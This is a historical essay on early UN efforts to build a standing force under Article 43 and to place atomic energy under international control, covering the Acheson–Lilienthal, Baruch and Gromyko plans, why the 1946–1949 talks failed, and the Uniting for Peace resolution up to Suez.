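Brazil's delegate, João Carlos Muniz, frankly described the plan's limits at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Fortieth Meeting* (1947) on 10 June. He said the UN was not a super-state and had only a "borrowed power", which depended on members for its soldiers, weapons and supplies. Because of the veto, he argued, the Council could use the force only against a smaller power. Abolishing the veto would not solve the problem, since a great power could still refuse to contribute to a force that might act against its interests. Muniz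 still wanted to go ahead with the plan as a first step that later governments could improve, and he supported comparable contributions.

The Council began with the articles on which the officers had agreed, and provisionally adopted them between 18 and 30 June with a few changes of wording, according to the United Nations' *Article 43*, a legal digest of the Council's practice. Delegates then turned to the contributions of the permanent members. On 25 June they asked the Military Staff Committee to estimate the force's size, apparently hoping that figures would make the principle easier to settle. They had a reply within five days, but it did not help them agree. Because they could not settle contributions, the Council never reached the disputes over bases, location or withdrawal. It adjourned the debate on 15 July and did not return to it.

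The officers continued their work for another year. In *Letter Dated 2 July 1948*, Vasiliev (1948), the committee's chairman, reported that all five delegations had submitted their estimates by 31 July 1947. A sub-committee had tried to reconcile them and reported that December. But the committee could not finish reviewing the force's size, or make further progress towards special agreements, until the Council settled the principles in dispute. The Council had not acted on those principles for almost a year. It was in effect waiting for the powers, while their officers waited for the Council. The Military Staff Committee still meets, but has never had forces to direct.

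### The Cold War or the veto

The most familiar explanation for the failure to create a UN force is the Cold War, and the timing fits. In March 1947, seven weeks before the committee reported, Truman asked Congress for aid to help Greece and Turkey resist communism, and separate talks on controlling atomic energy were stalling in the same months. The Soviet delegation stood alone on 11 of the 16 disputed articles. The Soviet Union feared American bases and aircraft around its borders, and the other powers did not want a Soviet vote to decide what they could contribute.

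The other five disputed articles fit this explanation less well. Two had three competing texts, with France on its own. On the other three, the Soviet Union sided with at least one Western power against another: with Britain and the United States on emergencies, with France on supply, and with China and the United States on how much to say about commanders. These smaller disputes would probably not have defeated the plan by themselves, but they suggest that even five friendly governments would have negotiated hard over their own soldiers, as Britain and France had done in the League. Stronger evidence comes from the years after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when the Council authorised many operations and people inside and outside the UN proposed new standing forces, yet no state signed a special agreement. The Cold War can explain why the talks failed in 1947, but not why governments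 left Article 43 unused after it ended.

A second explanation starts from Muniz's point about the veto. If the Council could never use the force against a permanent member or its close allies, no permanent member would lose much by letting the plan lapse. The governments knew this while they negotiated. In their annex, the French officers wrote that the committee's principles assumed unanimity among the five, and they expected the force to stop small conflicts from spreading. A great power that wanted to deal with a small aggressor could use its own forces and those of a few allies.

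The veto also helps to explain what the five permanent members argued about. Each could already block the force from fighting, but the veto gave them much less protection against what might happen before or after a vote, such as an American squadron being stationed near the Soviet border or troops staying on after the fighting ended. The Soviet Union could have vetoed every operation and still faced a UN-approved network of Western bases. Apart from supply, the main disputes were all about risks of this kind.

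The two explanations are more convincing together. Because of the veto, the force could do little for the great powers that they could not do themselves, while Cold War suspicion made the side effects look dangerous. Neither side had much reason to make a major concession for so modest a benefit. This interpretation rests mainly on what delegates said in public and in committee, and their governments may have had other motives. Smaller states had more to lose, since the force could have dealt with an attack by a neighbour. But the committee had planned for the permanent members to contribute first, so the talks broke down before the Council negotiated with anyone else.

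### What remains in law

Article 43 does not oblige a member to supply any particular forces until a special agreement specifies them. Without one, the Council can authorise states to use force that the Charter would otherwise forbid, but it cannot order a state to send troops. It has more power over trade. It can require all members to stop buying a country's oil, although it cannot require any of them to provide a ship to enforce the embargo.

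In 1947 the five powers failed to agree on common rules for where troops would serve, who would command them and when they would come home. Contributors have since settled these questions separately for each operation.

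## The plan for an international atomic authority, 1944–1946

Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the United States tested the first atomic bomb, and few of them knew about the weapon. By then a handful of scientists and officials had spent a year considering how to control it. Their proposals moved from sharing information to inspection, then to ownership and finally to punishment.

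### From openness to inspection

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who advised the American-led bomb project, feared an arms race after the war. He appealed to the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and to President Roosevelt in August (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, because an ally that found out afterwards would have strong reason to build its own. He put his hopes in openness among scientists and proposed no body to enforce it. Churchill distrusted him, and in September the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb secret.

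Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, also concluded that secrecy would not last. According to *The Manhattan Project*, that September they wrote that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, and that security would then depend on international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks.

In November 1945, Bush proposed to reach such an agreement in stages. Nations would first exchange basic scientific information, then gradually open their laboratories and factories to UN inspectors. In the last stage, they would commit their fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that can power a reactor or a bomb, to peaceful use. This order let the United States test Soviet good faith at little risk, since the first stage revealed little that Soviet physicists could not work out themselves.

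The General Assembly took up the idea of stages in January 1946, when it created the UN Atomic Energy Commission and told it that success at each stage should build the confidence needed for the next. The Assembly also asked for safeguards "by way of inspection and other means", and the next American plan dealt mostly with means other than inspection.

### Why inspection was not enough

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee to prepare the American position, which gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a government corporation that built dams and sold the electricity. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the group's physicist. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan and became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal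 Report. The consultants wrote it in about seven weeks.

The consultants started by trying to design a system of inspection. They unanimously decided that inspection could not be the main safeguard, because peaceful and military atomic work share most of their steps. A reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium for bombs. If governments may own such reactors as long as they promise to use them peacefully, an inspector who finds one learns very little, because the inspector still has to establish what the owner intends to do with the plutonium.

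Inspection would take a great many people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium by pumping gas through barriers. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and perhaps even students were working. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They also doubted that able scientists would take the job. Without them, the inspectors would fall behind and would not know how to look for factories that used methods they had never heard of.

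Rivalry made this worse, because a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong motive to start its own secret programme, even if it had signed the treaty sincerely. Inspection could detect some of these programmes but would not remove the motive. Governments later based the IAEA, which began work in 1957, on inspecting national plants, the approach the consultants had rejected.

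### An authority that owns the dangerous work

Barnard and colleagues proposed to transfer dangerous work from governments to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and building the weapon. The authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, and run the large reactors and separation plants. It would also research atomic explosives, so that nobody else would know more about them.

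Governments and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually build some power stations, with fuel leased from the authority. The consultants estimated that the authority's own plants would produce about half of all atomic power.

Ownership made a violation much easier to recognise. If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine is illegal whatever the ore is for, and the consultants called the opening of one a "red light". Detection was also easier because every known route to a bomb began with uranium, since thorium was useful only in combination with it, and rich deposits seemed to occur only in unusual geological conditions. A single hidden mine might escape notice, but a secret programme would also need a refinery, a reactor or separation plant, and a weapons laboratory, and the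 consultants thought nobody could hide all of these.

An authority that owned the mines and plants could also make the plants easy to audit and leave ore in the ground if it would be hard to track. Its engineers would check licensed reactors while giving their operators technical help. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, the consultants suggested it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the state to admit inspectors. The state could presumably have refused, but that would have alarmed other countries.

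### Plants in place of punishment

The consultants set no penalties for violators. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, explains this as tact: they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. But they also had a substitute for punishment, which depended on where the authority put its plants:

1. The authority's charter would spread plants and stockpiles among countries so as to keep a "strategic balance".
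2. If a government seized the plants on its territory, every other government would know at once.
3. The others could then take over the plants on their own soil and start making bombs too.
4. The first government, expecting this, would see little advantage in the seizure.

This arrangement needed no vote, so the Soviet Union, which could veto a Security Council resolution against itself, could not block an American decision to take over a plant in Tennessee. The plan relied on self-help as the deterrent and organised it in advance so that several states could respond from roughly equal positions.

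The balance would have protected some states much better than others. A country with no plant would have had nothing to take over and would have needed an ally that had one. A state that broke the agreement could choose when to do so and might already have secret bomb factories. If deterrence failed, an arms race would follow, though it would begin with a warning instead of a surprise attack. Spreading the plants would also spread the means of making bombs, so the consultants wanted to keep stockpiles small.

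In 1946 all the large atomic plants were in the United States, so there was no balance between countries to preserve. The consultants acknowledged that other countries had no protection except America's peaceful intentions or secret programmes of their own. During the transition the authority would take control of raw materials first, since everything else depended on that, and governments would negotiate much of the remaining timetable. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. The consultants told the American government that if the plan collapsed halfway, it would be in a favourable position, with plants still on its soil. Other countries would have to trust the plan for years before they had the security it promised.

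Acheson's committee was more worried about what the United States would give away. It estimated that the first disclosures to the UN might save as much as a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five years, though it doubted that any country besides Britain and Canada could work that fast.

### The mistake about denatured material

The consultants' list of safe activities relied on "denaturing", mixing fissionable material with another form of the same element so that it works as reactor fuel but not as an explosive. They wrote that this was possible for both uranium-235 and plutonium, and that reversing it would take a large plant and considerable skill. They thought a government that diverted denatured fuel from a power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

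Many readers thought denaturing was a technical solution. On 9 April 1946 the State Department released a correction by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer, which is reproduced in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They still expected denaturing to help, but wrote that in some cases denatured material could make a weaker bomb even without further treatment. A country that had already built the plants to purify it would need only some months to produce bombs in significant numbers.

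The consultants were still too hopeful about plutonium. Diluting uranium-235 with ordinary uranium makes it useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again, but the unwanted isotopes of plutonium only make a bomb harder to design. In 1962 the United States exploded a device using plutonium that it later described as reactor-grade. The plutonium in licensed power stations would therefore have been much easier to use in bombs than the consultants believed. This mistake does not weaken their case for international ownership, but it means the authority would have had to own more, and leave less to governments, than they had promised.

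### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch kept the proposals to put the dangerous plants under international management and to distribute them around the world. His main addition was "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators.

Baruch listed five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance:

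- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material suitable for one;
- seizing a plant or other property that the authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

He left governments to decide how severe the penalties should be and did not say who would impose them. He also suggested that courts could try individuals, as the Allies were then doing with Nazi leaders at Nuremberg.

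Baruch then argued that the Security Council veto should not apply to atomic violations. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission, while insisting that he meant only atomic agreements. He argued that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left too little time for debate.

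The consultants had dealt with the same danger by ensuring that other states could respond without a vote. Baruch kept their distribution of plants and added a legal right to punish, which would have mattered most against a small or isolated violator. Against a great power, other states would still have had to decide whether to fight. Some American officials would have preferred him not to raise enforcement. On 27 June, Doyle advised Acheson in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* (1946) that the talks should keep to the authority's functions and that it seemed unwise to discuss enforcement yet.

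Baruch also reduced the authority's part in mining. The consultants had wanted it to mine the ore itself. Baruch, whose advisers included the mining executive Fred Searls, spoke instead of "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with different kinds of control for different deposits. He wanted to disturb existing companies as little as possible. One of the authority's first jobs would be to survey the world's supplies of both metals, and nobody would plan production or distribution until everyone knew the results.

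Baruch was more specific about timing than the consultants had been. Once a control system was working and the punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Until then it would keep them, while the authority's surveyors began looking for uranium in other countries.

### Gromyko's ban

Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later. His three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) proposed a ban but no new authority. Parties would promise never to use atomic weapons and to stop producing and storing them. Within three months of the treaty's entry into force, they would destroy all their stocks of finished and unfinished weapons, which only the United States had at the time. Gromyko read out these terms again at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First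 Meeting* (1948).

Within six months, each party would also pass laws with severe penalties for anyone who broke the treaty. But a government that had decided to build a bomb would hardly prosecute its own officials for building it. Gromyko said critics had misread him. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of 31 July 1946, he told a committee that his plan presupposed action by the Security Council, including sanctions if necessary. Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* reports that he insisted the following March that the Council, where the veto applied, must be the only body to punish violators.

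Gromyko did not rule out international control. On 19 June 1946, the Australian delegation to the United Nations cabled home that he wanted a committee to study policing, control and sanctions, and that he had stressed unanimity without explicitly mentioning the veto (*Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*). In 1948 he argued that control made no sense until states had agreed on the ban it was supposed to enforce, and that the risk of cheating was an objection to any treaty. Every treaty does carry that risk, but most leave the injured state more time to respond than Baruch expected it to have after an atomic violation.

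The commission adopted a version of the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The table compares the three plans as their sponsors first presented them.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Authority owns or leases uranium and thorium, mines them and runs all dangerous plants | Authority runs dangerous plants and owns their product; control of mines varies | Stays with states |
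| Inspection | Mainly a search for illegal mines; licensed reactors get checks along with technical help | Similar, with assured access for the authority's staff | Left to a committee to study |
| Order of stages | Raw materials first; date for ending bomb production left open | Early survey of resources; bombs go once controls and penalties are working | Ban first; bombs destroyed within three months; control afterwards |
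| Who punishes | Nobody named; other states can take over the plants on their soil | Treaty fixes the penalties; nobody named to impose them | National courts and the Security Council |
| Veto | No special rule | None over penalties for atomic violations | Kept |

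## Why the atomic negotiations failed, 1946–1949

Baruch and Gromyko had both presented their plans by 19 June 1946, and their governments argued over them for the next three years without moving much closer to agreement. The UN Atomic Energy Commission consisted of Canada and the eleven countries then on the Security Council. It decided by majority vote but could only recommend a plan to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

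### From July to the December vote

On 1 July the US Navy tested an atomic bomb on a fleet of old warships at Bikini, a Pacific atoll. The next day the American delegation submitted the first of three early July memoranda setting out the details of its proposal. Later that month Gromyko told the commission that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

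The delegates then asked a committee of scientists whether control was technically possible. In October the scientists reported that they knew of no scientific reason why it should not be, but they did not address whether governments would accept it. The Soviet member called even the technical conclusion conditional, because the committee had relied mainly on what the Americans had chosen to publish.

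Some on the Soviet side thought their position was weak. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, an adviser to the Soviet delegation, complained to Foreign Minister Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who ran the bomb project, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether. The historian David Holloway traces what happened next through Molotov's cables to Stalin in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 29 October Molotov attacked Baruch's plan in the General Assembly as a device for preserving the American monopoly. The Americans answered that his disarmament proposals did not mention international control, so he asked Stalin to let him add inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed on 9 November.

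Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year, when several members would leave the commission. On 30 December, Kihss reported, Gromyko asked the delegates to consider the American recommendations item by item. He still objected to the clause removing the veto over punishments, but he accepted that the inspection agency could decide by majority "in appropriate cases". The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, then dropped the idea. Baruch moved to adopt the whole report, and it passed by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

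Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council and treat the abstentions as a veto. Kihss, writing on the day of the vote, and Holloway place it in the commission, where the abstentions did not block the plan. Truman told Baruch that the result was a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. Baruch left his post on 4 January 1947, leaving others the harder task of getting the plan through the Security Council.

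### Soviet inspection proposals and deadlock, 1947–1949

The Council could not agree on the report and sent it back to the commission in March 1947. The commission then considered twelve Soviet amendments, one of which called for the destruction of all bombs, finished and unfinished. The majority's report had used the word "disposal", meaning that technicians would dismantle the bombs and put the nuclear fuel to peaceful use. The Americans said that the fuel was the real danger and had to be controlled. The Soviet delegate would not discuss control apart from destruction, and the members could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

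In June 1947 Gromyko offered his most detailed plan for inspection. An international commission would check declared mines and plants periodically and could carry out special investigations if it suspected a violation. States would keep their plants, and inspectors would not live in the country. In a 1972 study for the US Congress, also called *The Baruch Plan*, the analyst Leneice Wu reports that American officials thought the proposals amounted to little more than bookkeeping. The majority complained that the proposals virtually ignored the problem of secret plants. Inspectors could search for such plants only if they suspected a violation, and the proposals gave them few ways to find grounds for suspicion.

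The majority used the commission's second report, that September, to try to answer Soviet objections about sovereignty. The agency would own dangerous plants and materials only as a trustee for all the signatories. The signatories would settle the distribution of plants among countries in the treaty, rather than leave it to the agency. The report contained 21 proposals on the rights and limits of inspectors, some of which would have required inspectors to get a court warrant before searching for secret plants. The vote was again ten in favour, with Poland abstaining, but this time the Soviet Union voted against. The Security Council, busy with Palestine and Kashmir, did not take up the report.

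In April 1948 the majority rejected the Soviet proposals, and in May the commission reported that it had reached an impasse and asked to suspend its work. After the Soviet veto in the Council that June, the General Assembly endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to six, with four abstentions, and told the commission to keep trying. The Soviet Union made a notable concession that autumn. It had always wanted a ban on the bomb before controls, but now proposed that treaties on both take effect at the same time. It had not changed its position on ownership or inspection, however, and the majority did not think that simultaneous treaties would solve the problem of timing, since inspectors would need much longer to start work than governments would need to declare a ban.

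The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The Assembly suspended the commission's work in November.

### Who would have to move first

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, wrote the best-known American criticism of Baruch's timetable in a letter to the president on 23 July 1946. Wallace thought the Soviet Union had two cards to play in the talks, because the United States did not know how far Soviet atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union had. The American cards were much better: a stock of bombs, factories making more, long-range bombers, and bases around the world. Because Baruch's plan began with a survey of raw materials, Wallace argued, Moscow would have to show its "only two cards" at once, and Washington would then decide whether to go on playing.

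The Commerce Department published Wallace's letter on 18 September because it expected a leak, according to *Wallace Again*, a newspaper report of that date in Papers Past. Truman dismissed Wallace two days later. In the public quarrel that followed, according to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch said Wallace's account of the plan was either misinformed or distorted, and Wallace blamed Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude for the impasse.

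Wallace had overstated how free the United States would be to decide everything later. The first American memorandum proposed that the treaty set the order and timing of the stages and the conditions for outlawing national bombs, which would have bound the United States legally. But the Americans never said what those conditions should be, promising only that bombs would be given up once the safeguards then working gave security to all. The commission also wanted to decide when each stage was complete, and it had just shown that it could outvote the Soviet Union by ten to nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call the arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have walked away after the early stages, conceding very little.

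American officials had their own reasons for going slowly. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces in Europe. Vannevar Bush told Acheson's committee that giving up the bomb in one step would therefore leave the Soviet Union militarily superior. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm against it. By January 1947 demobilisation had gone so far that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked", in the words of Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the talks whom Wu quotes.

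Gromyko's timetable had the same fault in reverse. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs and then wait for a control treaty that, as Soviet delegates admitted, might never come. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would benefit both sides fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Whoever moved first had to trust the other to follow. Baruch's stages seem lopsided to me, but even negotiators who wanted a balanced timetable would have found it hard to write one, because one side had bombs to destroy and the other had mainly information to reveal.

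### The Soviet programme and the closed state

Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Holloway warns against reading the cables of late 1946 as a sign that Stalin and Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, which required a counter-proposal that sounded reasonable. Gromyko, who had worked for Stalin and knew the talks from the inside, said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, but he said this forty years later.

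Moscow had much to lose from the first stage of Baruch's plan, because surveyors looking for uranium would have been searching for the supplies of a secret Soviet bomb programme already under way. The programme does not by itself prove bad faith. The United States also kept making bombs while it negotiated, and a government that expects talks to fail has good reason to keep its laboratories open.

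Inspection would have been difficult for the Soviet government to accept even without a bomb program to hide. Foreign inspectors with a right to travel, take measurements and ask questions could have told a future enemy which targets to attack and how weak the country was after the war. In July 1946 Gromyko said that the inspection Baruch wanted was irreconcilable with state sovereignty. He later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious", arguing that outside managers would interfere in a country's internal affairs.

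Some Americans had expected this. On 5 April 1946 Oppenheimer visited Baruch's home to discuss the report he had helped write. Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Oppenheimer thought the proposed system "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet one. Oppenheimer wanted to make an honourable offer anyway, to find out whether the Soviet government was willing to cooperate. During the drafting, John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, had wondered whether the plan might open up Soviet society. Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not expect an atomic treaty to settle the larger quarrel between the two countries.

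Gromyko rejected inspection almost entirely in July 1946, but by June 1947 he was proposing periodic visits. He never accepted resident inspectors or wide searches for hidden plants, which would have exposed the most.

### American confidence in the monopoly

Many American officials thought they had time to wait. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) reports that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need another ten or twenty years to build a bomb. Secretary of State James Byrnes regarded the bomb as a trump card in meetings with Soviet leaders. Baruch came to believe that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". Bush and Conant's wartime estimate of three or four years was much more accurate than Groves's, since the Soviet test came four years after the first American one.

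Officials also overestimated the American stockpile. In January 1946 a group of military planners assumed that 196 bombs were available, when the country had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how small the stock was. Secrecy had kept the figure from nearly everyone who was judging the value of the atomic monopoly.

Congress was another obstacle. Baruch won quick Senate confirmation by promising in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without Congress's consent. The Senate would have had to approve any treaty, including one that ended American control of American plants. Because the talks failed, it is not known whether the Senate would have approved such a treaty.

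### Whether the veto mattered

Baruch and Gromyko argued more bitterly about the veto than about anything else. Kihss called it the only major point on which they differed in December 1946. The American position was awkward, because the United States had insisted on a veto over enforcement when governments drafted the UN Charter. Baruch answered that states would accept this exception to the veto freely by signing the treaty.

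Several prominent Americans thought the fight over the veto was pointless. Within a week of Baruch's speech, the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse and a veto would make little difference. Acheson took the same view. Wallace wrote that once a violation occurred, the other signatories would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, up to declaring war. On this argument, war was the only real penalty for a great power, and other countries would not need the Security Council's permission to fight one that had chosen war.

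Baruch did not deny that the penalty might be war, but he again argued that agreeing on it beforehand would save time. He thought the consultants' plan might give as little as three months' warning, which governments might otherwise spend arguing about the punishment. He also wanted the American public to understand how little protection a warning gave. Shortly before the December vote, he said that only a country planning to break the treaty would want a veto. In Britain, The Spectator (1946) agreed that the plan could not work if any great power insisted on keeping the veto.

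Baruch had a better legal case than his critics allowed. The Charter's right of self-defence depends on an armed attack, and a government that seizes a uranium plant has not yet attacked anyone. Wallace's signatories might therefore have had no clear right to act without the Council. But Baruch's own delegation had suggested in its third memorandum that the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the steps that come before one. States could then have responded in self-defence without a Council vote, so a veto could not have blocked them.

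The veto would have mattered more if the violator were a small country under Soviet protection. Without it, a majority in the Council could have ordered every UN member to cut off trade with the violator, and the Soviet Union would have had to break its own Charter obligations to help its ally. But Lippmann's argument is hard to answer for the case that worried both sides most, a violation by one of the two great powers. The underlying difficulty, which Hancock had identified in April, was that countries might not be willing to punish a violator, and no voting rule could have changed that. Oppenheimer believed that Americans would act quickly, but Hancock remembered how other countries had watched Germany and Japan rearm, and doubted that Americans would use atomic bombs over a breach of a treaty.

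Even if the veto mattered little, the Soviet Union had reasons to defend it strongly. It could usually count on very few votes in the UN, and other members were already complaining about how often it used its veto. An exception for atomic energy might have become a precedent. Bechhoefer thought that Moscow took Baruch's demand as an attack on the whole postwar settlement, which rested on agreement among the great powers. He also thought that the demand gave Soviet diplomats an easy reason to reject the plan without discussing the details of control.

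The dispute over the veto probably did not prevent agreement. Baruch, the veto's most determined opponent, left in January 1947. Over the following year the delegates argued mainly about ownership, inspection and the order of steps, and made no more progress on those than they had on the veto.

### Was there ever a chance?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They point to growing mistrust, conflicting interests around the world and very different expectations of what a treaty should do. In their view, the Truman administration had by mid-1946 lost whatever hope it had, and both governments then negotiated largely for propaganda. They caution that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the result, and that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

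Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that when he began his research, his only sources on the Soviet side were official statements, vague military writings and what the American government chose to say. The archives have since opened further, but most of the cables he discusses date from the last three months of 1946. They are good evidence of how Stalin and Molotov handled the talks once both plans were public, but much weaker evidence of whether Stalin considered a bargain before Baruch spoke.

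Other writers put more weight on missed chances. Wu argues that American planners tried to design a system that would work and gave little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation but not all of it. Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Oppenheimer thought the United States should have approached Soviet leaders directly at the highest level instead of relying on a UN commission. Summerscales also writes that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report before Baruch changed it, but cites no Soviet document for this.

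The most specific missed chance was Gromyko's offer to let the control agency decide some matters by majority vote. Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have asked which matters he meant, since this would have moved the argument from the veto to the less sensitive subject of the agency's powers. Wu, following Bechhoefer, dates the offer to a Soviet amendment of 1947 and blames Baruch for holding out, although Baruch had resigned by then. But Gromyko had used almost the same words on 30 December 1946, with Baruch in the room, and Baruch responded by calling for a vote. The United States would have given up little by exploring the offer. Doing so might have produced a clearer Soviet plan for inspection six months earlier, though Gromyko's June 1947 plan suggests that the two sides would still have been far apart.

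Even a sincere American offer could have failed. The consultants who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report believed in its plan, but Oppenheimer, who was one of them, doubted that the Soviet system could live with it. Gromyko added to his remark about Stalin's bomb that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If he was right, each government refused to disarm partly because of what it expected of the other, and the causes of the failure were less separate than the word "overdetermined" implies. An earlier date for ending American bomb production might have tested that expectation, but nothing in the cables suggests that it would have stopped the Soviet programme.

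## Uniting for Peace, the Certain Expenses opinion and the financing crisis, 1950–1965

Baruch had tried to remove the veto by treaty, which required Soviet agreement. In 1950 the United States found a way around the veto without Soviet agreement. When a veto blocked the Security Council, the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, would act in its place.

### Korea and the Soviet boycott

The Americans got the idea after a lucky Soviet absence allowed the Security Council to act on Korea. In January 1950 the Soviet delegate walked out because the Nationalist government still held China's seat after losing the mainland to the Communists. He was still away when North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. The Council found a breach of the peace that day, and on 27 June it recommended that members help the South repel the attack. On 7 July it asked contributors to put their troops under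 an American commander.

The Soviet Union called the Security Council's decisions on Korea illegal because it had been absent, and Article 27 of the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. The other members treated an absence like an abstention, which does not count as a veto. The Council could only recommend action, since no state had promised forces under Article 43. Sixteen countries sent combat troops, but the Americans and South Koreans did most of the fighting, and Truman had sent in American aircraft and ships before the Council recommended military action.

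The Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, returned to the Security Council on 1 August, when it was his country's turn to preside. On 6 September he vetoed an American resolution condemning North Korea. The United States could veto any repeal of the earlier resolutions, so the war continued under the UN flag. But the Council could no longer pass new resolutions against North Korea, and the Soviet Union was unlikely to repeat the mistake of staying away in the next crisis.

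### What Resolution 377 allowed

Acheson, by then secretary of state, took a plan to the Assembly that September. The Assembly adopted it on 3 November by 52 votes to five, with the Soviet Union and its allies voting against and India and Argentina abstaining. The main text is the UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), also known as Resolution 377(V).

The first paragraph of the Uniting for Peace resolution applies when there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and the Council has failed to carry out its responsibility for maintaining peace because its permanent members disagree. The Assembly must then consider the matter immediately. It may recommend collective measures to members, but it may recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not for a threat to the peace.

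If the Assembly is not in session, it can hold an emergency special session within 24 hours. Any seven members of the Council, or a majority of all UN members, could call one. The Council then needed seven votes for a decision; it now needs nine. Calling a session counts as a procedural decision, so a permanent member cannot veto it. The Assembly also changed its rules so that an emergency session would take up the question in a full meeting without first sending it to a committee.

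Other paragraphs of the resolution tried to give the Assembly the observers and troops it lacked. A Peace Observation Commission of 14 countries, including the Soviet Union, could report from any area of tension, but only if the state concerned let it in. The resolution also asked each member to keep units in its armed forces ready to serve the UN promptly when the Council or the Assembly recommended it. A Collective Measures Committee, with no Soviet member, would study how to use them. In a companion resolution, the Assembly urged the Council to put Article 43 into effect as soon as possible.

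The request for units was much weaker than Article 43, because governments would decide for themselves what to prepare and would release it according to their own constitutional processes. Even so, only a handful named any units. Most replied in general terms or said they had already committed their forces to Korea or to regional defence. The committee reported on methods of collective action but never had any forces to organise.

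The Soviet Union argued that the whole resolution broke the Charter. Article 11 lets the Assembly discuss threats to peace and make recommendations, but requires it to refer to the Council any question on which "action" is necessary. If "action" included sending troops, the Assembly had no authority to recommend it. The resolution's supporters answered that the Council's responsibility for peace was "primary", which implied that another body had a secondary one.

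The Assembly first used its new role against China, whose troops had entered the Korean War in late 1950. After a Soviet veto in the Council, the Assembly found in February 1951 that China had committed aggression, and in May it recommended an embargo on arms and strategic goods. Governments that already supported the war mostly complied, but the recommendation did not bind the Soviet Union, China's main supplier.

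### Suez and Hungary

The procedure had its greatest success in 1956, against two of the governments that had voted for it. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, and Britain and France soon joined the attack to recover control of the Suez Canal. In the Security Council, Britain and France vetoed calls for a ceasefire, but they could not veto the motion to call an emergency session of the General Assembly.

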